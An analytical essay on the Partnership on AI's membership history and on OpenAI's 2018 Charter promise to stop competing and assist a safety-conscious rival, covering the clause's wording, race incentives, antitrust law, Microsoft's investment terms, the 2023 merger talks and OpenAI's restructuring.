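According to WARC, the Partnership had 70 members by October 2018, including universities, UNICEF and the United Nations Development Programme. By October 2020 it had more than 100, and over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups. The Partnership thanked about 140 funders and partners in its *Annual Report 2025*. In July 2026 it put the figure at more than 150.

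Baidu joined on 16 October 2018 as the first member from mainland China (Partnership on AI, 2018), though a Hong Kong university was already a member. Baidu's AI leaders were to take part in the working groups, and Lyons called the company's admission an important step towards a truly global partnership. CNN (2018) reported that Baidu joined during a trade war in which the Trump administration was accusing Beijing of stealing American technology, and that China had banned some of Baidu's new partners from its market.

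Baidu's membership lasted less than two years. WIRED reported its departure in June 2020, in an article that Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) excerpted on the 18th. Lyons said the company had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to resume membership in 2021. According to IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, Baidu said that it shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing a renewal. Money may have been part of the reason, since many companies were cutting costs in the first months of the pandemic, but an annual contribution to a non-profit is unlikely to have been a heavy burden for one of China's largest internet companies. Baidu is also absent from the 2025 list, which suggests that it did not leave merely to save money for a time. That list includes no other Chinese developer, although it does include Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation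 that works on AI safety. Baidu was already one of the few labs people were watching in 2016, and if political tension was behind its departure, the number of competitors had little to do with it.

Access Now, an international organisation that campaigns for digital rights, resigned on 13 October 2020 after about a year. It had joined in the hope of creating and enforcing "accountability mechanisms", and had argued even then that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards (Access Now). In its resignation letter it gave these reasons:

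- Civil society had an ever smaller role in the Partnership.
- It had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of member companies, or got them to consult civil society regularly.
- Members' views were so far apart that the resulting papers were of little use to it.
- It wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, and the Partnership's papers could not be brought into line with that position.

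The last of these was partly a disagreement about policy. The Partnership had published an educational guide to facial recognition without saying whether anyone should use it. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which was campaigning against it, so no paper could have satisfied both sides. The complaint about company behaviour is separate and more serious, because the Partnership existed to influence companies.

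Lyons replied in an interview with VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years but its early work was starting to produce results. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes, and work on fairness and transparency that she believed had influenced how companies handled those questions internally, though she declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said that the Partnership chose case by case where taking a position would have most effect. Her point about time was reasonable in 2020, and DeepMind's adoption of the data-labour advice two years later partly supports it. Her example of the unnamed companies is less persuasive, since nobody outside could check whether they had changed.

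Lyons left at the end of January 2021 (Lyons and Horvitz, *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*), and Rebecca Finlay, who still runs the Partnership, took over. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were all members when Access Now resigned, but are not on the 2025 membership list. The American Civil Liberties Union is still on it.

### Whether it was ever a channel between labs

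The Partnership may have begun as a line of communication between the leading labs and lost that use when it admitted a hundred other organisations. It grew out of conversations between those companies' scientists, and Suleyman's announcement called it a significant step towards "breaking down barriers between AI teams across leading companies". People speak less freely about a dangerous weakness in an unreleased system when campaigners and journalists are in the room. Consistent with this, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up the separate Frontier Model Forum for safety work among the leading developers in July 2023, while the Partnership was still drafting its guidance (ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?*).

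But in the same announcement, Suleyman presented the Partnership as a way to open the conversation to a wider community. The founders gave half the board to outsiders from the start and said they would publish the group's work and discussions. In the launch release, which the trade association MESA reprinted, Horvitz said he was "thrilled" to have people from ethics, law and policy involved. The next day, in a blog post to which Horvitz contributed, the computer scientist Greg Hager welcomed the Partnership as a way for industry and academics to keep talking to each other (Hager (2016)). Reporters at the time saw a further purpose, and Parloff thought the Partnership aimed at least partly to calm public fears about AI.

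Lyons told Congress in 2018 that the Partnership had been a body for many kinds of interest group "from the outset". The documents of September 2016 and the order of events support her account, though she had a reason to present the Partnership that way after its membership had grown. The non-profit directors and the first wave of new partners arrived in 2017, and the first working groups started in 2018, each with one chair from a company and one from a non-profit. The founders had done hardly any joint work on their own that a larger membership could disrupt. The working group on "safety-critical AI" dealt mainly with uses such as health care and transport, where a mistaken prediction can kill someone, and had little to do with rivals neglecting safety while developing AGI.

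The founders therefore probably never intended a private channel, though some of their scientists may have hoped the Partnership would also bring closer contact. Growth did cause problems. Access Now complained that papers were too diluted to be useful, as one would expect when facial recognition vendors and their opponents have to agree on a text. But the founders wrote tenets without deadlines, inspections or penalties when they had only five companies to satisfy, including most of the known contenders. Unlike the American nuclear industry's inspectors, the Partnership could not inspect its members' operations and had no regulator behind it, and a smaller membership would not have changed that.

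### The tenth year

In 2026 the Partnership works on many subjects besides the conduct of the leading labs. Its recent papers cover how to detect failures in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) while they are running, and how independent parties can check AI systems. It has programmes on jobs, on human relationships with AI and on the use of AI in large companies, which is also the subject of a forum it announced in February with the bank JPMorganChase. The partners it welcomed in April included the law firm DLA Piper and MLCommons, with which it held a workshop on AI safety in 2024 (Partnership on AI). Its new board leaders, appointed in March, come from BBC R&D, Capital One and the non-profit sector, and none comes from the companies building the most capable models (Partnership on AI).

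Helen King of Google DeepMind joined the Partnership's board in 2025. Of the five American developers in the White House accord of September 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI are on the Partnership's 2025 list, but Anthropic and xAI are not. The Partnership covers the leading developers less completely than its founders did in 2016, mainly because two important labs have appeared since.

At a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the Partnership announced two projects to find out whether organisations keep their commitments (Partnership on AI, *Responsible AI Takes Shape*, 2026). The first is the Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will report their actions and the results. The second is an annual report that will assess whether those actions work, using a method that people from outside the membership will help guide. Finlay explained the need for the projects in the accompanying press release,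 carried by KBEW 98 Country, saying that "the responsible AI field does not lack principles" but does lack proof.

Outside assessments of the Partnership's recent work are scarce. Several American government bodies, including the standards institute NIST, have cited its papers, which suggests that officials find them useful but not that any lab has changed a release. The new projects could provide some of the missing evidence if labs report their failures as well as their achievements. But organisations can report only by invitation, and the early contributors the Partnership has named are BBC StoryWorks and a programme of the think tank New America. The public will be able to see the hub in spring 2027.

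## OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and assist: its terms and gaps

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI offered on its own to give up its place in the field, which none of the Partnership on AI's rules required of a member. Under the heading "Long-term safety", OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the specifics "in case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

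The whole promise takes three sentences. Lawyers usually call it the Assist Clause.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" could be a university group, a government programme or a division of Google. A reckless project would not qualify, however far ahead it was. But OpenAI did not specify whose values count or how anyone would measure a project's attention to safety. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) found no measurable criteria in the text, and he considered this a more basic problem than the risk that OpenAI would change its criteria later.

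The Charter's other principles suggest that, at a minimum, a value-aligned project would presumably want AGI to benefit everyone and would avoid concentrating power unduly. That still leaves hard cases, such as a lab that cares a great deal about safety but is bad at it. It also leaves room for personal distrust. OpenAI's founders had written only months earlier that they feared Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship, so they might well have refused to call his lab value-aligned, even though it was the one most likely to be ahead in 2018.

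The rival must also come "close to building AGI before we do". This could mean that the rival is likely to finish first, or that it gets close while OpenAI is still some way off. Suppose OpenAI gives its rival a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and itself 55 per cent. The rival will probably finish first, but OpenAI is close too and could argue that nobody got close before it did. In the 2013 race model, the danger is greatest when leads are narrow, as in this example. The promise to give way matters least when one lab is far ahead, although its wording is clearest in that case.

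The figure of a better-than-even chance of success within two years makes the promise sound more precise than it is. OpenAI gave it as an example of what a trigger "might be", so it could use a different one in practice. "Success" presumably means building AGI, but it could also mean building it safely, which is a higher bar. OpenAI did not specify whose forecast would count. The rival's own staff know most about its progress, but they may exaggerate it to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulators.

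An even chance also leaves a lot of doubt. If a rival has a 50 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, and its chance per year stays the same after that, there is a 25 per cent chance that it won't have succeeded after four years. OpenAI would then have given up its own attempt for a project that turned out to be years from finishing. OpenAI could wait until it was more certain, but help that arrives a month before the rival finishes can't do much for safety.

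"Stop competing" had a fairly clear meaning in 2018, when OpenAI was mainly a research group. Now that OpenAI also sells a chatbot, it could mean anything from cancelling the largest training runs to leaving the market. OpenAI also promised only to stop competing with "this project", the one it would assist, so it could apparently keep competing with everyone else.

"Start assisting" is just as vague. It could mean anything from lending a few engineers to a full merger. OpenAI did not mention merging, though some people call the promise "merge and assist". OpenAI also set no minimum amount of help and did not ask for anything in return, such as a say in how the rival would use AGI.

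OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". It could hardly have settled them in advance without knowing which project it would be helping, or when. But the other project might refuse help because it feared leaks or thought it could manage alone, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would then still have to stop competing.

The rival would have a say only in those terms. OpenAI alone would judge whether the rival was close, value-aligned and careful. The Charter does not assign this decision to anyone within OpenAI, though the non-profit's board was the natural body to make it. The Charter also sets no deadline and gives outsiders no way to challenge a refusal.

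### How the promise fits with the rest of the Charter

Two other passages make the promise seem to follow from OpenAI's purpose. The first principle says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must with a beneficiary. If humanity would be better off with OpenAI helping a rival, a director who took this duty seriously would have to vote to help, even if OpenAI ceased to matter. OpenAI also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, which is relevant because the people who know enough to judge a rival's progress often have careers that depend on beating it.

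OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", meaning AGI that benefits everyone. Read literally, this covers another lab's success only if OpenAI's work helped, though people often take it to cover any lab's safe success. The literal reading gives OpenAI a motive to assist a rival, because the rival's success would then fulfil OpenAI's mission too.

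The principle on technical leadership is in tension with the promise to stop competing. OpenAI argued that to influence what AGI does to society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. The two commitments can both hold if OpenAI competes to stay near the front until the last couple of years before AGI, then stops and assists if someone suitable is ahead. A lab near the front also has more help to offer the leader than one five years behind.

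Staying near the front changes a lab in ways that make such a promise harder to keep. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", which come from people who want something in return. By the time it was in a position to help another lab, its staff would have spent years trying to win, which is also what its backers would have paid for. Until then, staying close would add to the pressure on whichever lab was leading.

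A smaller tension in the Charter is that OpenAI expected to publish less research because of safety and security concerns. If other labs did the same, each would know less about its rivals' progress as AGI came closer. OpenAI's promise depends on judging that progress, so it would become harder to apply just as it came due.

### What it was supposed to do to incentives

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of an attempt to adopt a structure that "aligns our incentives with a good outcome". In the terms of the 2013 race model, the promise should lower OpenAI's enmity, which is how much it minds a rival winning.

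In a hypothetical case, a lab called Alder has made the promise, and another called Birch, which is slightly ahead, has not. Alder values building safe AGI itself at 10 and a disaster at 0. If Alder helps Birch, there is a 90 per cent chance that things go well. If Alder races, both labs hurry, the chance falls to 60 per cent, and Alder wins in 40 per cent of the cases that go well.

If Alder values Birch's safe success at 8, helping is worth 7.2 to it and racing only about 5.3. If it values Birch's success at 3, helping is worth 2.7 and racing about 3.5. Helping is the better choice only if Alder values Birch's success above roughly 4.4, nearly half as much as its own. Publishing a promise does not make a lab's leaders care that much, but it can attract employees who do and give them something to cite later.

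The calculation leaves out how Birch reacts. Birch made no promise, and whichever lab first gets close to AGI now stands to lose its nearest competitor and receive that competitor's help, so there is more to gain from moving fast. Birch might postpone a few months of safety testing to reach the trigger sooner and count on Alder's people to do the testing afterwards.

A defender of the promise could answer that cutting corners is a risky way for Birch to win Alder's help, since Alder will help only if it considers Birch careful. Birch would also know that once it was clearly ahead, Alder would no longer be close behind and it could slow down. I think this defense works only if Alder can see what Birch is doing. Otherwise, Birch can win Alder's help by looking careful, which is easier than being careful.

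Alder can also cheat, or fool itself, by judging every rival unsafe. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observed that each leading lab may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. A promise to yield only to careful rivals does not change the mind of a lab that already thinks no rival is careful.

A precise test written in 2018 would probably have measured the wrong things, and might have obliged OpenAI to help a dangerous project that passed it. A public promise also makes evasion more embarrassing, because the lab's leaders have to explain to their own staff why a rival with similar safety practices doesn't qualify. But embarrassment is a weak sanction for a company that believes it is about to build the most valuable technology in history. It would be better to let outsiders judge whether a project qualifies, and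 OpenAI could have provided for that without defining the criteria in advance.

The promise's effect also depends on the number of labs. It would end a race between two labs, but if there were five, Birch would still have three rivals that had promised nothing, so it might not be able to slow down at all after Alder stopped competing. If two careful labs were both close to AGI, Alder would also have to choose which to assist, and OpenAI's text has no rule for choosing.

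### A case with two labs

Suppose that in January Alder's forecasters, working from Birch's papers, job advertisements and chip purchases, give Birch a 35 per cent chance of AGI within two years. In September Birch releases a much better model, and they raise their estimate to 55 per cent. Alder's head of product thinks 40 per cent is more accurate. Birch's chief executive, who is raising money, has been telling investors 80 per cent. Alder's directors accept the forecasters' estimate and conclude that the trigger condition has probably been met.

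They then have to judge Birch's safety work. Birch does not want to show it to a company that is still a competitor, so the two agree on an outside evaluator, which tests Birch's unreleased model and reports only whether it passed certain checks. The model passes, but one director objects that Birch's owner would have too much power. The board votes four to three to go ahead.

Negotiations begin in November. Alder wants a seat on the committee that approves releases, and it wants Birch to spend the time it gains on testing. Birch wants staff and chips quickly, with no conditions. Alder also has to decide whether to stop its own largest training run. Stopping now would leave it little to bargain with, but carrying on would mean it was still competing, possibly for months. Alder eventually agrees to halt the run on the day of signing, and Birch accepts an extra six months of testing.

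The transfer starts in March. Alder can't order its 1,000 researchers to work for another company. Perhaps 600 go to Birch, 150 stay to work on safety, and 250 take jobs at a third lab, Cedar, which has made no such promise. Alder owns 40,000 of its 100,000 chips and rents the rest under contracts that might not let it pass them on. Of the chips it owns, Alder keeps 10,000 for safety research and lets Birch use 30,000.

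If Birch uses the chips to test its model, the help makes AGI safer, but if it uses them to train the next one, the help only makes AGI arrive sooner. The same goes for Alder's unpublished research, some of which would make any system more capable. "Assisting" covers both kinds of help, and a leader in a hurry would probably prefer the kind that speeds it up.

In June Birch hits a technical problem, and the forecasters cut its chance of success to 35 per cent. Alder no longer has the staff to resume its own programme. OpenAI's text has no provision for reversing the process, so the March agreement would have had to include one. Cedar, with 250 new researchers, is now the closest competitor.

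### Why competition law stands in the way

Alder's directors would have needed a lawyer well before March, because an agreement between rivals to stop competing is what competition law, which Americans call antitrust, forbids most firmly. The fullest study of the problem is *AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher. It examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under European Union law, including the stop-and-assist clause.

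The main EU rule, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements between businesses that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An informal understanding counts as an agreement, and companies can break the rule by making an agreement they never act on. The rule can apply to non-profits and to American companies with customers in Europe. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

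The American counterpart is Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Private parties can also sue for three times their losses.

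Both laws require an agreement, so a promise that one company makes alone is usually safe. Hua and Belfield saw OpenAI's clause, as it stood in the Charter, as this kind of promise. The legal risk arises if competitors respond with promises of their own. Hua and Belfield pointed to an investigation of container shipping lines, in which the European Commission took the preliminary view that companies could break the EU law by publicly announcing future price rises, even without any direct agreement. They therefore advised OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt the clause.

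This advice makes it harder to fix a problem with one-sided promises, which may give an advantage to a faster rival that has made no such promise. The natural remedy is for every lab to make the same promise, but labs that coordinate their promises go beyond stating their intent and move closer to something a regulator could call a cartel.

A lab that carries out the promise by slowing down, moving its researchers to safety work or dismissing them stays outside Article 101 if it really decides alone. Telling the leader when and how it will do so could be enough to bring it within Article 101. OpenAI also promised to assist the leader. As Felstead noted, "stop competing" might pass as unilateral, but the leader would presumably have to consent to being assisted, and OpenAI itself wrote of agreements. An American court might then see two competitors agreeing to limit output.

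#### An agreement to help the leader

European law allows some joint research. Under the exemption in force when Hua and Belfield wrote, two competitors could work together on AGI that would improve or replace their existing technologies if their combined market share was no more than 25 per cent. Two leading AI labs might well exceed that. If AGI created a new market, the exemption could cover the research and seven years of sales, but not if the agreement limited output or eliminated effective competition in innovation.

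Companies outside that exemption can still defend their agreement under Article 101(3) if they prove four things:

- The agreement improves products or promotes technical progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The agreement restricts competition no more than it needs to.
- It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Alder and Birch could claim that their agreement makes AGI safer, but they would have to prove it. Hua and Belfield thought this would be hard because regulators generally assume that racing gives consumers better products. The companies would also have to show that a milder measure, such as more auditing, would not have worked as well.

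The fourth condition creates what Hua and Belfield call a catch-22. An agreement is more likely to be lawful if it preserves more competition, but it then does less to ease the race. An agreement between the only two serious contenders could end the race, but it would leave no competition at all. A regulator therefore has the most reason to object in the kind of small field that made the promise seem workable. In a field of ten, two labs could cooperate at less legal risk, but the other eight would keep racing.

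Hua and Belfield also advised labs to cooperate as early as possible, because an agreement harms competition more when both companies are close to launching a product and could have finished it alone. OpenAI's example of a trigger is late by that standard, coming about two years before AGI is expected. Hua and Belfield's other suggestions are easier to follow. They suggested that the assisting lab stay open and move its research staff to AI safety, and that the two labs combine different skills, since cost savings are easier to prove than safety gains.

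Even checking whether the trigger has been met can create antitrust risk. To judge how close its rival is, a lab needs information such as the rival's research plans and results, which competitors must not exchange. Hua and Belfield thought a research institute or a body like the Partnership on AI could reduce the risk by doing the monitoring, as the evaluator does in the invented case.

#### A merger, or just moving the staff

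If Alder and Birch merged, they could decide internally to slow down, since Article 101 doesn't cover agreements within one corporate group. But they would probably first need the authorities to approve a merger between two leaders. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* cites American guidelines of 2023 that warn against mergers that let a firm restrict what its rivals need to compete, and a large stock of AI chips could fit that description. The European Commission has rewritten its own merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

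Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Divide Responsibility Over AI Antitrust Oversight* explains that deals in which one company takes on another's staff without buying it, often called acqui-hires, usually do not need the advance filing that American law requires for large mergers. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the antitrust division at the US Department of Justice, warned in 2024 that officials would "not hesitate to act" if such a deal differed from a merger only in form. A transfer of 600 researchers and 30,000 chips from the second-placed lab to the first, with a promise to stop competing, would be an obvious candidate for such action.

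#### An agreement to slow down

Labs might instead agree to pause or slow down together. This is legally the hardest form of cooperation, because an agreement not to develop or release products looks like the kind of limit on output that American courts condemn without hearing a defence. Felstead found that the risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Labs that each decide for themselves under public pressure run little risk. Separate contracts with an auditor who can order a pause are easier to defend than a direct agreement, but they still tie one company's output to another's test results. Monitoring and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also good evidence that an agreement exists.

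Antitrust law may not accept safety as a reason for agreeing not to compete. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allowed that a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders, but he doubted that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out.

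David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argued that agreements to prevent catastrophic risk increase output in the end and that the law protects them, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French report of September 2026. European carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts paid about a billion dollars in fines for then agreeing not to do better than the law required, according to the same report. That case shows the risk of agreeing to do less for safety, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree to do more if that slows them down.

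#### Cooperation that carries less risk

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection under antitrust law. Courts judge the research under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Felstead thought well-drafted safety research could qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. So two labs have a fair defence if they test each other's models, but may not have one if they agree to hold back a model that fails.

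Sharing warnings about security flaws is safer still. In 2014 the American authorities said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that statement as a model for AI. The statement may not settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Hua and Belfield also consider promises to give away extraordinary profits fairly safe if each company signs separately with a trust. If companies first agreed among themselves to sign, they might limit their sales to avoid having to pay, but a regulator would find that hard to prove.

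### What labs and officials said in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of American competition law, had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, which left companies with less guidance. Anthropic asked for clarity about whether and how labs could work together on safety standards. The two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in early 2026. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, reports that the comment period closed in May and that the guidelines had not been replaced by the time the article appeared.

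In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an intentional slowdown and wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI didn't need a waiver to talk and had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, since both could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint.

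Other officials were more open to cooperation, though not to an exemption. Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any leading lab that had a concern. Kanter, by then out of office, said that the law did not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security (Mondaq reports both statements). In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

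Much of this disagreement comes from people talking about different things. Lehane was talking about conversations and Kanter about safety and security work, both of which are probably lawful already. Neither said a lab may agree with a rival to stop competing. An official's reassurance also wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, some of whom had already sued.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, on behalf of subscribers across the country, over an alleged pact to slow development. As evidence, they cited public statements that the other companies' leaders made in response to Amodei's essay on the day he published it. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company doing so by its own decision, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.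 Hua and Belfield had warned about five years earlier that matching public statements could lead to such an allegation. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) carried a continuing debate over whether existing law was enough for agreements of this kind.

A lab that wanted to keep a promise like OpenAI's could use a procedure called a business review to ask the Justice Department how it would view a particular agreement. Congress could also amend the research act to allow pauses with a clear safety reason and a time limit. Felstead thought the cleanest solution was a statute requiring every developer to stop at a given level of danger, because companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring with anyone. He thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.

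## What happened to OpenAI's promise after 2018

According to TIME, Dario Amodei wrote most of the Charter while he was OpenAI's vice president for research. He left in 2020 and, with six other former OpenAI employees, founded a competing lab, Anthropic, within three years of OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival. By then OpenAI also had an investor that stood to lose a great deal of money if OpenAI ever stopped competing.

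### Microsoft's investment and the reported veto

OpenAI's non-profit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, as Quartz (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

The most damaging claim about the promise concerns the first of these deals and comes from a New Yorker investigation that drew on more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary, a "merge and assist" clause was Amodei's top safety demand during the negotiations, and he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. Tech Brew writes that he wanted the clause in the Charter, but the Charter was by then fifteen months old and already contained the promise, so he was presumably asking that the 2019 investment leave it intact.

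This is one participant's account, reported second-hand, and Amodei now runs a direct competitor. But he took the notes before he had a company to promote, which makes them more credible. Large investors also commonly ask for a say over mergers, so OpenAI would have had to bargain for an exception.

Testimony at the trial in May 2026 partly supports the claim of a veto. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described three deals through which his company obtained a right to participate in OpenAI's "major decisions" where they affected its commercial use of the technology. A merger with a rival lab would surely have been such a decision. However, a right to participate may be weaker than a veto, and the report does not mention mergers or specify which of the deals created the right.

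If it existed, it would have ruled out a merger, the fullest form of assistance. OpenAI could still have cancelled its training runs and lent engineers to the leader. But Microsoft also had a licence under which only it and OpenAI could sell products based on OpenAI's technology. Handing unpublished methods to a competitor that sold its own models might well have breached that licence. OpenAI would have been left with the kinds of help that least affected Microsoft's business, such as advice on safety testing.

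Microsoft also had reasons to oppose the other half of the promise, that OpenAI would stop competing. Microsoft earned money from OpenAI through payments for cloud computing, a share of profits and a return on its equity, all of which would have shrunk if OpenAI had stopped. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its own shareholders and that he wanted to protect the investment. This was an ordinary duty, and Microsoft itself had never promised to stop competing with anyone.

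### The term that withheld AGI from Microsoft

One term of the partnership gave Microsoft rights only to technology that OpenAI developed before AGI. Once OpenAI built AGI, the non-profit could decide what to do with it, including not selling it. People sometimes confuse this term with the promise in the Charter, which applied to a rival's success rather than OpenAI's own.

Both needed someone to decide what counted as AGI. With billions of dollars at stake, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their answer several times, as Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, documents:

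- In 2019 OpenAI announced only that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".
- Under an agreement of 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information reported this in December 2024.
- From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.
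- In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 whatever progress its technology made, and that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032.

Willison concluded that the last change ended the term. The term had lost much of its force six months earlier, when the 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology even after AGI, according to Nadella's testimony.

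The Charter's trigger stayed the same throughout. Microsoft stood to lose income if OpenAI ever decided that a rival had met it, but OpenAI was unlikely to be forced into that decision, because the trigger was vague and OpenAI judged for itself whether it had been met. Microsoft therefore had little reason to ask for a more precise one. The changes of April 2026 may have made the promise slightly easier to keep, since a non-exclusive licence leaves OpenAI freer to share its technology. It is unclear whether Microsoft still has a say over mergers.

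### The merger talks of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board voted 4–0 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. It relied partly on a document by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had discussed the document's subject with the independent directors, who then asked him to collect supporting screenshots.

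The board then approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. In *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, Palazzolo cited a person with direct knowledge who said the approach was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Amodei quickly declined the job, and it was unclear whether the merger proposal led to serious discussion. Reuters also reported an approach about both the job and a merger.

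Sutskever's deposition, made public two years later, suggests that the idea went a little further. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reported that he told lawyers Anthropic had initially expressed "excitement" about a merger. He said the talks failed because of "practical obstacles". Marketing AI Institute guessed that these were probably the complex agreements both companies had with investors.

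Sutskever also testified that other directors were a lot more supportive of the merger than he was, and said Helen Toner had suggested it. Toner publicly disputed this soon after. Sutskever was under oath, but he was recalling a chaotic weekend two years earlier, and both had reason to care how their part in it looked. The two sides were in contact and nothing came of it, and neither the dispute nor the press accounts cast doubt on that.

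Nothing in this reporting suggests that anyone invoked the Charter's promise. The reported purpose of the merger was to find a new chief executive. The situation also fitted the promise badly. OpenAI had promised to assist a project that was about to win, but it had released GPT-4 that March and people generally considered it the leader. The merger would have joined the leading lab with a smaller one, whose chief executive would probably have run both. Nobody is reported to have argued that Anthropic had an even chance of building AGI by late 2025.

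A director who thought Altman was endangering OpenAI's mission could still have seen a merger with Anthropic as serving the promise's purpose. It would have removed one competitor from the race and put the combined lab under Amodei, whom the board considered more careful. That reasoning would have relied on trust in Amodei and had little to do with how close anyone was to AGI.

The following days probably matter more for the promise than the talks. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds said they would accept. The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, testified that he changed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

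If the same board had instead voted to stop competing and assist Anthropic, as it had the legal authority to do, the staff could have left for Microsoft and continued much the same work there. OpenAI's promise did not bind its employees, and by 2023 Microsoft was ready to hire them and already had the computers and a licence to the technology. OpenAI would have kept its promise, but the race would have had as many competitors as before, with Microsoft in OpenAI's place.

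A vote to keep the promise might have met less opposition than the vote to dismiss Altman. The directors could have pointed to a published text that every employee had been able to read before joining, and the decision would not have looked like a personal quarrel. But employees whose shares were about to lose most of their value would have been hard to persuade.

### What the restructuring did to the promise

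In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. A separate non-profit would pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education, and would have no more control over the business than any minority shareholder. The proposal did not mention the promise to stop and assist. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the plan, listed the promise's fate as "unknown" under both this proposal and a revised version from May 2025.

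In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that a for-profit OpenAI could not credibly keep the promise. The court refused the filing, so it never ruled on their argument. Their worry is understandable, because a non-profit board whose first duty is to humanity can give up a valuable business without wronging anyone it owes a duty to. Once directors also answer to shareholders, giving up the business takes hundreds of billions of dollars from those shareholders, who can vote and sue.

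The new structure doesn't forbid OpenAI from keeping the promise, since a PBC's directors may put its public purpose ahead of profit. But the former employees were concerned with whether OpenAI could make the promise "credibly". A rival deciding whether to slow down needs some confidence that OpenAI will really stop, and it would have less if the directors were free to choose profit.

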